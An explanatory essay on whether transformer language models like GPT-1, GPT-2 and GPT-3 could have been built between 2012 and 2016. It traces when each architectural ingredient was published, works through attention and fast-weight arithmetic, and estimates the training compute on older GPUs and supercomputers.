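# Could transformer language models have been built years before 2018?

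## What is being asked, and what did the first GPT model consist of?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model in June 2018, and today's chatbots come from the same line of work. Could someone have built such a model between about 2012 and 2016, with the processors, text and methods of those years? The answer matters today because if the machines of 2013 were capable of much more than anyone got out of them, the same may be true of current machines.

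*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gave a translation program soft attention, a learned weighted look-up over the words of the source sentence. Looser forms of the idea are older. The program still read its input one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) dropped the word-by-word reading, kept the attention, and named the result the transformer. GPT-1 followed in June 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020.

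The transformer was published in June 2017, twelve months before GPT-1. A GPT could have been built more than a year earlier only if the transformer had been invented sooner or another kind of network could have been used instead.

### Predicting the next token

The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Mary hurt", a decent model might give "herself" a probability of 0.2, "her" 0.1 and "Tuesday" almost 0.

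Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, millions of adjustable numbers that start out random. To train the model, the program checks which token really came next and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. This number is the loss. The loss is 1.39 if the probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. For each parameter, the program then uses calculus to compute the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Together, these rates are called the gradient. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this on new stretches of text is called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token that comes next.

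Before 2017 the usual network for the job was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. It belongs to the recurrent networks, which work through a text in order and carry a memory forward. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it to predict text one character or one word at a time. At step t the network has the current token xₜ, its own previous output hₜ₋₁, and a list of numbers cₜ₋₁ that serves as its memory. From these it computes three "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Leaving out some small terms, the update is:

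cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

W and U are tables of learned parameters, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i how much new material is added, and the output gate o how much of the memory appears in the output. In the sentence "Mary hurt herself", the network can store something like "female, singular" in its memory at "Mary". The forget gate then has to stay near 1 for those entries at "hurt", or the information is lost before it is needed at "herself". The memory stays the same size however long the text is, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-size list worsened the translation of long sentences.

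### Queries, keys and values

Self-attention removes the relay. Every position gets direct access to every earlier one. The network multiplies the vector (the list of numbers) for each token by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors. The query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that it passes on. With all the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the whole operation is

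softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ holds the score of every query against every key: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The division by √d keeps the scores small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

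Here is the calculation for the last word of "Mary hurt herself", with invented numbers, d = 2 and a query of (2, 0) for "herself":

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | (5, 5) |

The output at "herself" is the weighted sum of the values, (8.61, 1.39), which is mostly the content of "Mary". In a real model, these numbers come from matrices that gradient descent has adjusted so that useful words score highly.

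A language model must predict the next word without access to it, so the program sets the score of every later word to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. "Mary" can then use information only from itself, and "hurt" only from "Mary" and itself. A transformer runs several of these look-ups, called "heads", side by side, each with its own matrices. It then passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network, and repeats both steps in every layer. Attention by itself ignores word order, so at the start the network also adds a vector for each position to the vector of the word there.

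### Why one trains in sequence and the other in parallel

The LSTM's update at each step depends on hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the first word. In a text of 512 tokens, the network can't start on the last token until it has processed the 511 before it. In self-attention, the computation at one position doesn't depend on the result at any other position in the same layer. The whole text is available during training, so one matrix multiplication produces all 512 queries, another produces all the scores, and the program can compute the loss for every next-token prediction in a single pass. Only the layers have to be computed in order. Vaswani and colleagues give the minimum number of sequential operations per layer as O(n) for a recurrent layer, meaning that it grows with the length n of the text, and O(1), a constant, for self-attention.

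Self-attention saves time mainly because it doesn't have to process tokens one after another during training. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n²d multiplications and a recurrent layer nd². With 512 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, those are of the same order. But graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and a recurrent layer's long chain of small steps leaves much of the chip idle. Training an LSTM on many separate texts at once uses more of the chip, but long texts eventually use up the memory. The transformer's advantage applies to training, since it also produces one token at a time when it generates text.

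An LSTM can be trained less sequentially if the network is changed. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes the parallel training of an adapted LSTM with 7 billion parameters. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) rearranges the chain into a tree of merges, so that 512 tokens need about nine consecutive rounds, though its experiments cover only formal languages, which are sets of artificial strings that follow fixed rules. Both papers came about a decade too late for the years in question, and the LSTM available from 2012 to 2016 had to process tokens in sequence during training.

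### GPT-1 itself

The first GPT model, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues), has twelve transformer layers with twelve attention heads each. Every token is a vector of 768 numbers, which widens to 3,072 inside the feed-forward parts, and the model can use at most 512 tokens at a time. Its size is usually given as 117 million parameters. That figure comes from the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which lists a model of that size as equivalent to the original GPT. A count by hand gives about 116 million. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in the layers of a standard transformer as about 12 × layers × width², which here is 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million. The table that turns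 some 40,000 different tokens into vectors adds another 31 million.

Training had two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in text from BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance. OpenAI estimated the text at about 5 gigabytes, and the model went through it 100 times. The team chose books because they contain long unbroken passages, whereas another collection of about the same size had its sentences shuffled. At the end of pretraining the model's perplexity was 18.4, which means its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a random choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

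To fine-tune the model for each task, the team took a copy of the pretrained model, added one small output layer, and trained it further on labelled examples, usually for three passes. They rewrote every task as strings of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question to each candidate answer in turn, and the model scored each string.

The fine-tuned model beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve benchmarks, many of them set by networks designed for a single task. It scored 86.5 on choosing the right ending for a short story, where the previous best was 77.6, and 59.0 on reading questions from school exams, where the previous best was 53.3. Much of this performance came from pretraining on books. When Radford and colleagues trained the same network directly on the tasks, without pretraining, its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

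GPT-1 was much more limited than a chatbot, though. It had no training in following instructions or holding a conversation, and each task needed its own fine-tuned copy. It could do badly when there was little labelled data. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, with 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0, while an older LSTM system scored 61.7. The team also tried the model without fine-tuning. To judge a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the likelier next word, which was right about 80% of the time. On question answering, a similar method did worse than a simple sliding-window baseline. OpenAI listed "still brittle generalization" among the drawbacks.

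### Counting the arithmetic

Whether an older machine could have trained such a model depends on how much arithmetic the training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that everyone uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so four more. "Tokens" counts every token processed, including repeats. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, multiply 6 by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-1, OpenAI's own figure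 works out to about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total for models like these. Studies also differ on which parameters to count. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, Kaplan's team excluded the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, while the later Chinchilla study included them. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3, but it changes GPT-1's count from 85 million to 117 million. That is a factor of 1.4, which is still small compared with the gaps between successive GPT models.

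### Several questions under one name

"Could GPT have come earlier?" can mean quite different things, beginning with which GPT.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training compute | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | about 5 GB of books | about 10²⁰ FLOP | fine-tuned for each task |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | about 10²¹ FLOP | prompted, with patchy results |
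| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | prompted with a few examples |

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and it attempted translation and question answering without fine-tuning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts the cost of its final training run at only about $43,000, for 32 of Google's chips running for a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, and people had trouble telling its short news articles from human ones. Training GPT-3 took more than three thousand times as much arithmetic as training GPT-1, so a computer that is ample for GPT-1 can be far too slow for GPT-3.

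The answer also depends on what we assume researchers in 2012 to 2016 would have known. If a good laboratory had received the full GPT recipe in 2013, with a promise that it worked, it would have needed only engineering and money. Without the recipe, it would have had to find every part itself and believe the project was worth funding before seeing any results. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, by the essayist Gwern, sketches a path from simple counts of word sequences to the transformer, in which nearly every step fixes an obvious flaw in the previous one. But Gwern calls this an imaginary history, and finds the arrival at queries, keys and values the trickiest step even there. The real transformer took a huge amount of trial and error. Gwern's path is therefore poor evidence of how long researchers would have needed to find the transformer, even though it looks short in hindsight.

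The answer also depends on what counts as a GPT. If it must be a transformer, then the transformer would have had to be invented earlier than 2017, but this isn't necessary if any model of equal ability counts. In the GPT-1 experiments, Radford and colleagues trained a single-layer LSTM in the same two stages, and its average score was 5.6 points below the transformer's. Whether that result is a failure or a near miss depends on how strict the definition is.

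"Could" is also ambiguous, since something may be possible but too expensive for anyone to do. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes a simulator from the research group Epoch AI in which older hardware can train even a model on the scale of GPT-4, two generations after GPT-2, but at a much higher cost.

A calculation by the blogger dynomight shows how much the answer depends on the question. In November 2005 the fastest computer in the world, BlueGene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, that machine could have trained it in 41 days. This figure is rough, because the estimates that dynomight collects for GPT-2 run from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ and no machine runs at its peak speed for weeks. At the 33% of peak that OpenAI reported for GPT-1, training would have taken four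 months. So, judging by the arithmetic alone, GPT-2 could have been trained in 2005 by someone who already knew the recipe. It could not have been discovered unaided, because nobody had the transformer or several of the training methods that GPT-2 relied on, and the laboratory worked on nuclear weapons. GPT-3 was out of reach even with the recipe, because BlueGene/L would have needed 35 years at full speed to train it.

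dynomight also imagines a case in between. Survivors of a collapsed civilization rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember one sentence about language models: that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text will produce a useful one. Would they wait until they had the computers of 2018? dynomight thinks not, and calls it debatable.

People who ask why GPT-1 came in 2018 tend to favor one of two explanations. One, the idea-limited explanation, is that the computing was affordable well before then, but researchers lacked the method, or the belief that a large training run using it would be worthwhile. In support of this, Gwern observes that even GPT-3, though expensive for the field, was cheap compared with scientific, commercial or military budgets.

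According to the compute-limited explanation, computing was too slow and expensive, either for the final training run or for the many experiments that would have led researchers to the method and persuaded them it worked. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* summarizes this view as "Algorithms and data are downstream of compute", meaning that more computing power in earlier decades might also have brought the missing ideas sooner.

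## Which parts of the recipe existed before 2017?

Almost every part of GPT-1 had been published by the summer of 2016. The table gives the date of the first paper or preprint for each part, and an older technique that could have done roughly the same job.

| Part | What it does | In print | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural next-word prediction | supplies the training task | 2003 | tables of word counts, much weaker |
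| Dropout | switches off random numbers in training, which discourages memorizing | July 2012 | more text, fewer passes over it |
| Soft attention | looks up relevant words | September 2014 | fast weights (1991), less precise |
| Adam | adapts the step size for each parameter | December 2014 | RMSProp (2012) |
| Highway and residual connections | carry the gradient through many layers | May and December 2015 | none as simple, though the LSTM has a similar device |
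| Subword tokens | split rare words into common pieces | August 2015 | characters or whole words |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | reuses a language model for other tasks | November 2015 | ready-made word vectors, which carry over less |
| Layer normalization | keeps the numbers in a workable range | July 2016 | careful starting values and fixed scaling |

The oldest part is the training task, predicting the next word. Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in 2003, using a fixed window of earlier words. Mikolov and colleagues used a recurrent network in 2010. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton used one to generate text character by character in 2011, and Graves followed with LSTMs in 2013. Fine-tuning came later. In November 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained an LSTM to predict the next word, or in a variant to reproduce its input, then used the resulting parameters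 as the starting point for a text classifier. OpenAI used the same two-stage procedure in 2018, with a transformer and a collection of books.

In a twelve-layer network, the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the layers. If each of eleven layers halved it, the first layer would receive about a two-thousandth. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). The derivative is then 1 + f′(x), which stays close to 1 when f′(x) is tiny, so the gradient still reaches the earlier layers. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this for image recognition in December 2015. Highway networks, introduced seven months earlier, mix x and f(x) with learned gates. The LSTM's additive memory similarly helps preserve the gradient across time steps, and akmaier's *Five Months in Munich* traces the principle to a diploma thesis that Sepp Hochreiter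 submitted in June 1991.

Layer normalization is the latest item in the table, so it matters whether a network could have been trained without it. It takes the list of numbers at each position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalization, from 2015, computes these statistics over many positions at once. Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*, avoided it because it would give a text predictor information about later words. But Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, trained a deep translation network at Facebook without layer or batch normalization. They chose random starting values so that each layer's output would vary about as much as its input. Adding two equally variable quantities doubles the variance, so they multiplied the sum at every residual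 connection by √0.5. They also used weight normalization, a related method from early 2016.

That network used convolutions, small filters that slide along the text, so its success doesn't prove that a deep transformer would have trained as smoothly without layer normalization. Still, the scaling takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so it is unlikely to have determined when GPT appeared.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, is probably more delicate. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter with small but steady gradients moves as fast as the others. Gehring and colleagues successfully used Nesterov momentum, which has one step size for all parameters, but transformers tend to train badly with it. RMSProp is a better substitute. Geoffrey Hinton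 presented it in a 2012 lecture course, and in 2013 Graves trained a network to generate handwriting using RMSProp with momentum, a combination very close to Adam.

Subword tokens are convenient but not essential. The method of Sennrich, Haddow and Birch starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until it has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of pieces. A model can use single characters instead, as one of Graves's did, but the same passage then takes several times as many steps. A model that uses whole words can't handle a word outside its vocabulary.

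Vaswani and colleagues tested some of these choices by changing one at a time in their smaller translation model. The unchanged model scored 25.8 in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It scored 24.6 without dropout, 25.7 with learned position vectors instead of fixed ones, and 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight. Multiple heads were among the transformer's few new components, and the model was only slightly worse without them.

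### From an aid to the LSTM to a replacement for it

The remaining part is attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues used in their 2014 translation program only to assist recurrent networks. Turning this into a transformer required using attention within a single text, removing the recurrence, and stacking many attention layers. Different groups completed different steps between 2015 and 2017.

In March 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues came close to the transformer with end-to-end memory networks, which they tested on language modeling. Their model stored each earlier word as two vectors, one for matching and one for content, which served as keys and values. It looked words up with softmax weights over several rounds instead of reading them one after another. But only the query changed from round to round. The stored vectors came directly from the individual words, so "bank" had the same vectors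 next to "river" as next to "investment". In a transformer, each layer updates the vector at every position, and later layers look up the updated vectors.

*Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, January 2016) put attention inside an LSTM. The network keeps the states of all earlier words. At each new word it scores these states, takes their weighted sum, and continues from that sum instead of from the last state alone. On a small standard corpus of about a million words, its perplexity was 108, against 115 for an ordinary LSTM with the same memory size, and a three-layer version reached 102. The scoring formula includes the weighted sum from the step before, so training is no more parallel than with a plain LSTM.

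A team at Google dropped the recurrence five months later. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if the first sentence is that Bob cannot sleep because of a thunderstorm, matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to see that "Bob is awake" follows. The network compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, using dot products and a softmax, and adds up the results. With 382,000 parameters, not counting word vectors, it was right 86.3% of the time, the same as the Edinburgh network with 3.4 million. An optional layer of attention within each sentence raised its accuracy to 86.8%.

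By June 2016, self-attention without recurrence existed and could run in parallel. But the network that used it had only a single layer of self-attention on top of ready-made word vectors, and very little information about word order. For example, it classified "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence in which the horses do the pulling and the dog is a passenger. It was also only a classifier, so it couldn't generate text.

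In October 2016, Kalchbrenner and colleagues at DeepMind built ByteNet, a translation network whose output half is a language model with masking of later characters, residual connections, layer normalization and fully parallel training. Apart from attention, this is most of GPT-1's design. ByteNet connected distant characters through convolutions with gaps between their inputs. The spacing doubles from layer to layer up to 16 and then restarts at 1, so 30 blocks cover a long stretch of text. On a standard test with Wikipedia text, ByteNet scored 1.31 bits per character, compared with 1.67 for Graves's LSTM (lower is better). But information from distant characters still has to pass through several layers, and unlike in attention, the weight a filter gives a position doesn't depend on the character there.

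ConvS2S, a translation network by Gehring and colleagues at Facebook, appeared in May 2017, about a month before the transformer. It had position vectors, residual connections, parallel training and dot-product attention in every decoder layer, and it used slightly different vectors as keys and values. It beat a strong LSTM system by 0.5 BLEU on English to German and 1.6 on English to French, and translated roughly ten times as fast. But its attention ran only from the translation to the source sentence, and words within each sentence interacted through convolutions. Replacing those convolutions with the same kind of attention would have produced something very like a transformer.

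The Google group was already working on that step. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four people behind the sentence-pair network, wanted to go further with self-attention. Advisor Perspectives (2023) describes the mood among many of the company's researchers as "If it ain't broke, don't fix it". Uszkoreit has recalled that the plan to discard the existing architectures raised eyebrows, and that he had some disagreement at the dinner table with his father, who had won Google research awards. According to *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, a newspaper feature, early prototypes worked on English-German translation, and the veteran engineer Noam Shazeer overheard Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani discussing them in a hallway.

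The note on contributions that Vaswani and colleagues printed in 2017 matches these recollections on the main points, which is useful because people tend to tidy their stories of success. According to the note, Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working models, and Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product and the multiple heads. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days on new software that greatly sped up the research. Getting from the sentence-pair network to the transformer took about a year and eventually involved eight people, at a company that had plenty of processors.

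### Fast weights, 1991

One candidate for an ancestor is much older. An ordinary network's parameters stay fixed once training ends. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then in Munich, proposed a pair of networks in which the "slow" one reads the input and rewrites the parameters of the "fast" one at every step, so that those parameters act as a short-term memory. He called the slow network's job programming, hence the name fast weight programmer. In modern notation, the most useful version of the rule is

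Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

The slow network turns the current token into a key k and a value v. The product vkᵀ is a table of each number in v multiplied by each number in k, and the network adds that table to its memory W. It reads the memory by multiplying W by a query q.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this is self-attention without the softmax. Without the softmax, attention multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results, which gives v₁(k₁ᵀq) + v₂(k₂ᵀq) and so on. Moving the brackets gives (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q, and the part in brackets is W.

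The numbers for "Mary hurt herself" make this concrete. The raw scores were 4, 0 and 2, so the output without softmax is 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (5, 5) = (50, 10). A fast weight network reading the same three words ends up with

| W | | |
|---|---|---|
| first row | 25 | 5 |
| second row | 5 | 25 |

and multiplying this by the query (2, 0) gives (50, 10) again. Dividing by the sum of the scores, 6, turns it into (8.33, 1.67), not far from the (8.61, 1.39) of ordinary attention. Ordinary attention had to keep three keys and three values to get there. The fast weight network kept four numbers, and it would still have only four after a thousand words.

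In the 1991 equations, as Schlag and colleagues give them, the current input itself serves as the query, without its own learned matrix, and there is no division by the total. These differences are easy to remove. The lack of softmax is more serious, because softmax provides what Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call sharp discrimination among stored items. Doubling the query in the example to (4, 0) leaves the three words' shares in the linear version at two thirds, zero and one third, but with softmax it raises the weight on "Mary" from 0.77 to 0.94. A network with softmax can therefore learn to pick out one word almost exclusively, even among hundreds.

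A table of fixed size also fills up. Keys of d numbers can point in at most d directions at right angles to each other, and if the table holds more than d entries, every look-up also returns parts of other entries. Schlag and colleagues trained networks to store random pairs of keys and values and recall one. With keys of 64 numbers, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention could handle several hundred. They also trained language models of about 90 million parameters, a little smaller than GPT-1, on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 29.6 and the linear one 33.0.

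They then changed the rule for writing to memory, so that the network retrieves the value stored under a key and corrects it instead of adding the new value to it. Widrow and Hoff had published the underlying correction rule in 1960. With this change, perplexity fell to 31.5. When the models carried their memory from one stretch of text to the next, the additive version broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the corrected one reached 29.4.

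Judging by those results, a GPT with fast weights would have been somewhat worse than one with softmax attention, but still useful. Current practice supports this. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and MiniMax-01 among the recent large models that use linear attention. These hybrids keep softmax attention in some layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in such models the linear layers help build the query and the softmax layers perform the look-up.

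In 1991 Schmidhuber had a weaker form of the transformer's central look-up, but he lacked the deep stack with residual connections and had not tested his network on a large body of text. Training was awkward because the obvious method has to store a copy of W for every step. The same algebra, applied in reverse, lets a linear-attention network train on all positions at once, but Ba and colleagues did not connect fast weights with attention until 2016, when attention was already popular. Researchers in 2012 could have found half of the GPT recipe in a twenty-year-old paper, but they had little reason to look there unless they already knew the recipe.

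### An imagined route and the real one

Gwern's invented history of the transformer starts with a program that counts which words follow which. It fails on combinations that aren't in its data. If similar words have similar vectors, examples of "the queen spoke" also help the program predict "the king spoke". In Bengio's 2003 model, a neural network learns those vectors. That model has separate weights for each position in its window, which becomes unmanageable as the window grows. The next step is to slide one shared set of weights along the text, which makes the model a convolution. Adding gaps between the inputs, as ByteNet did, extends its reach, though information still needs many layers to cross a long text.

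The next step lets every position mix with every other in one layer. At first the mixing weights are the same for every input, as in a Google design called MLP-Mixer. Deeper versions are hard to train, so residual connections are added. Then the weights are made to depend on the words, first within a small neighborhood and finally across the whole text. In this last version, called self-attention, the layer calculates how relevant each word is to every other. Position vectors restore information about word order, and several small attention heads work better than one big one.

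The trickiest step is from filters that depend on nearby words to queries, keys and values. Gwern suggests going through "hard" attention, in which each word can draw on only one other word, and then lifting that restriction. Another historical problem with this route is that it uses MLP-Mixer, which dates from 2021, four years after the transformer, so nobody in 2015 could have built on it.

The researchers of 2014 to 2017 got past the difficulty by starting with translation, where a soft look-up is naturally useful because a program has to match words in one language with words in another. Once Bahdanau and colleagues had built one, others could apply it within a single text. This makes the 2014 translation work look more important than any later step. It also suggests that inventing the transformer in 2012, before neural translation had taken off, would have been much harder than it appears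 from the later record. Even with the look-up, the final design took trial and error, as Gwern concedes and Parmar's many variants illustrate.

### The date by which the parts were available

Every part of GPT-1 except layer normalization was in print by December 2015, when residual connections appeared, eighteen months before the transformer. Layer normalization followed in July 2016, still eleven months before the transformer. The best single answer is the end of 2015, because layer normalization seems the easiest part to replace, possibly with careful scaling. Someone using highway connections instead of residual ones could in principle have built the network itself in May 2015, though Dai and Le's paper on pretraining came only that November.

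A gap of eighteen months is short, since the Google team needed about twelve of them to get from a one-layer classifier to the finished design. GPT-1 took another year, although the network changed little in that time. The 2017 transformer was a translation system in which one half read the source and the other wrote the translation, and Liu and colleagues showed in January 2018 that the writing half could work alone. Perfectly alert researchers, working without hints and with the parts arriving when they did, might have built a GPT in 2016, two years early at most. Building one before then would have required the parts to arrive sooner.

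Researchers given the recipe in advance would not be limited by publication dates. A residual connection is one addition, layer normalization uses a mean and a standard deviation, and Adam keeps two running averages. A competent programmer in 2012 could have written all three in an afternoon from a one-page description. The rest is matrix multiplication, exponentials and gradient descent, all standard by then.

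Groups in Edinburgh, at Google, at DeepMind and at Facebook all came within a step or two of the transformer between January 2016 and June 2017. This is good evidence that another team would probably have found the design within a year or two if Vaswani's group had given up. In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) expects that research would have flourished along other lines, such as LSTMs with a little attention added, if the transformer paper had never come out.

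It is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because the groups were reading one another's work and building on the same result, the 2014 attention paper, which they all cite. Uszkoreit worked on both the sentence-pair network and the transformer. Parikh and colleagues took their attention within sentences from the Edinburgh paper, and Vaswani and colleagues thank Nal Kalchbrenner, who worked on ByteNet, for comments and inspiration.

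We also can't tell from the cluster what caused it. If the 2014 paper supplied the missing idea, we would expect a burst of follow-up work within two or three years. But faster graphics processors would also have produced a burst, because laboratories everywhere could buy them at about the same time.

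## Could the processors of 2012 to 2016 have trained one?

A laboratory that already knew the method could have trained GPT-1 in a month on about 67 graphics cards of a kind that NVIDIA had sold since 2010. By the same calculation, GPT-2 would have taken about 270 of those cards for three months, and GPT-3 about 85,000. These figures come from dividing the number of arithmetic operations in each training run by the speed of the cards. They leave out memory, the links between cards and the state of the software, which would have added little to the requirements for GPT-1 but a great deal to those for the larger models.

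### How much arithmetic each model took

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on one machine with eight graphics cards, which ran for 30 days. Each card had a top speed of 12 × 10¹² operations a second, and OpenAI assumes that it achieved 33% of that. This percentage is the utilisation. Multiplying the four numbers gives

8 cards × 30 days × 12 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 0.95 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, kept up for one day

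OpenAI reports that training GPT-1 took a total of 0.96 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total was about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's note gives the card as a "P600", but this must be a typo for NVIDIA's P6000, since a P600 is about ten times slower.

The rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives nearly the same result. Five gigabytes of English is about 1.25 billion tokens at four characters each, so a hundred passes over it come to 125 billion tokens. Multiplying that by 6 and by 117 million parameters gives 8.8 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations.

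GPT-2's figure is less certain because OpenAI didn't publish it. The four estimates that dynomight collects differ partly because they assume different amounts of text. The lowest, 1.9 × 10²⁰, counts a single pass over the training data, though OpenAI made several. One of the two highest, 2.5 × 10²¹, is for another model of the same size that was trained on 14 times as much text. As a separate check, Willison quotes Karpathy's account that GPT-2 was trained for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, they would do 2.4 × 10²¹ operations in that time at full speed, or 8 × 10²⁰ at a third of full speed. A round figure of 10²¹ is therefore reasonable.

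The figure for training GPT-3, 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, is much more reliable because Brown and colleagues published both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. It equals about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

### Dividing by the speed of a card

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used two GTX 580 gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The card's top speed is 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. At 30% utilisation it does 4.7 × 10¹¹ a second, or 4.1 × 10¹⁶ a day, so training GPT-1 would take 2,000 card-days. That is nearly three years on two cards, or a month on 67.

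The table shows the same division for two later cards. The K40's speed comes from an OpenAI survey of large training runs, and the P100's comes from Vaswani and colleagues.

| Card | Speed (FLOP per second) | GPT-1 in 30 days | GPT-2 in 90 days | GPT-3 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (2010) | 1.58 × 10¹² | 67 cards | 270 | 85,000 |
| K40 (2013) | 4.2 × 10¹² | 25 | 100 | 32,000 |
| P100 (2016) | 9.5 × 10¹² | 11 | 45 | 14,000 |

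Supercomputers had far more capacity. Titan, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in late 2012, had 18,688 NVIDIA K20X cards, each capable of about 3.9 × 10¹² operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, the whole machine could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-1 in an hour, GPT-2 in 13 hours and GPT-3 in five and a half months.

The figure of one hour for GPT-1 is unrealistic, though. The program has to adjust the parameters after each batch of text before it starts the next, so the cards can share only one batch at a time. GPT-1's batches had 64 passages of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in all, which is fewer than two for each of Titan's cards. It would be more natural to put one passage on each of 64 cards, and training would then have taken 13 days. The estimate for BlueGene/L in 2005 assumes full utilisation and also has a similar weakness, because that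 machine had 131,072 slow processors and even GPT-2's larger batches would have given each of them only four tokens.

### How far the answer moves with utilisation

All these figures depend on the 30%. For the GTX 580, other values give:

| Utilisation | GPT-1 in 30 days | GPT-2 in 90 days | GPT-3 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 cards | 810 | 255,000 |
| 30% | 67 | 270 | 85,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 160 | 51,000 |
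| 85% | 24 | 96 | 30,000 |

Using 50% of a card's peak speed instead of 10% reduces the number of cards needed almost as much as replacing a GTX 580 with a P100. So a laboratory with good programmers and old cards could have kept up with one that had new cards and poor software.

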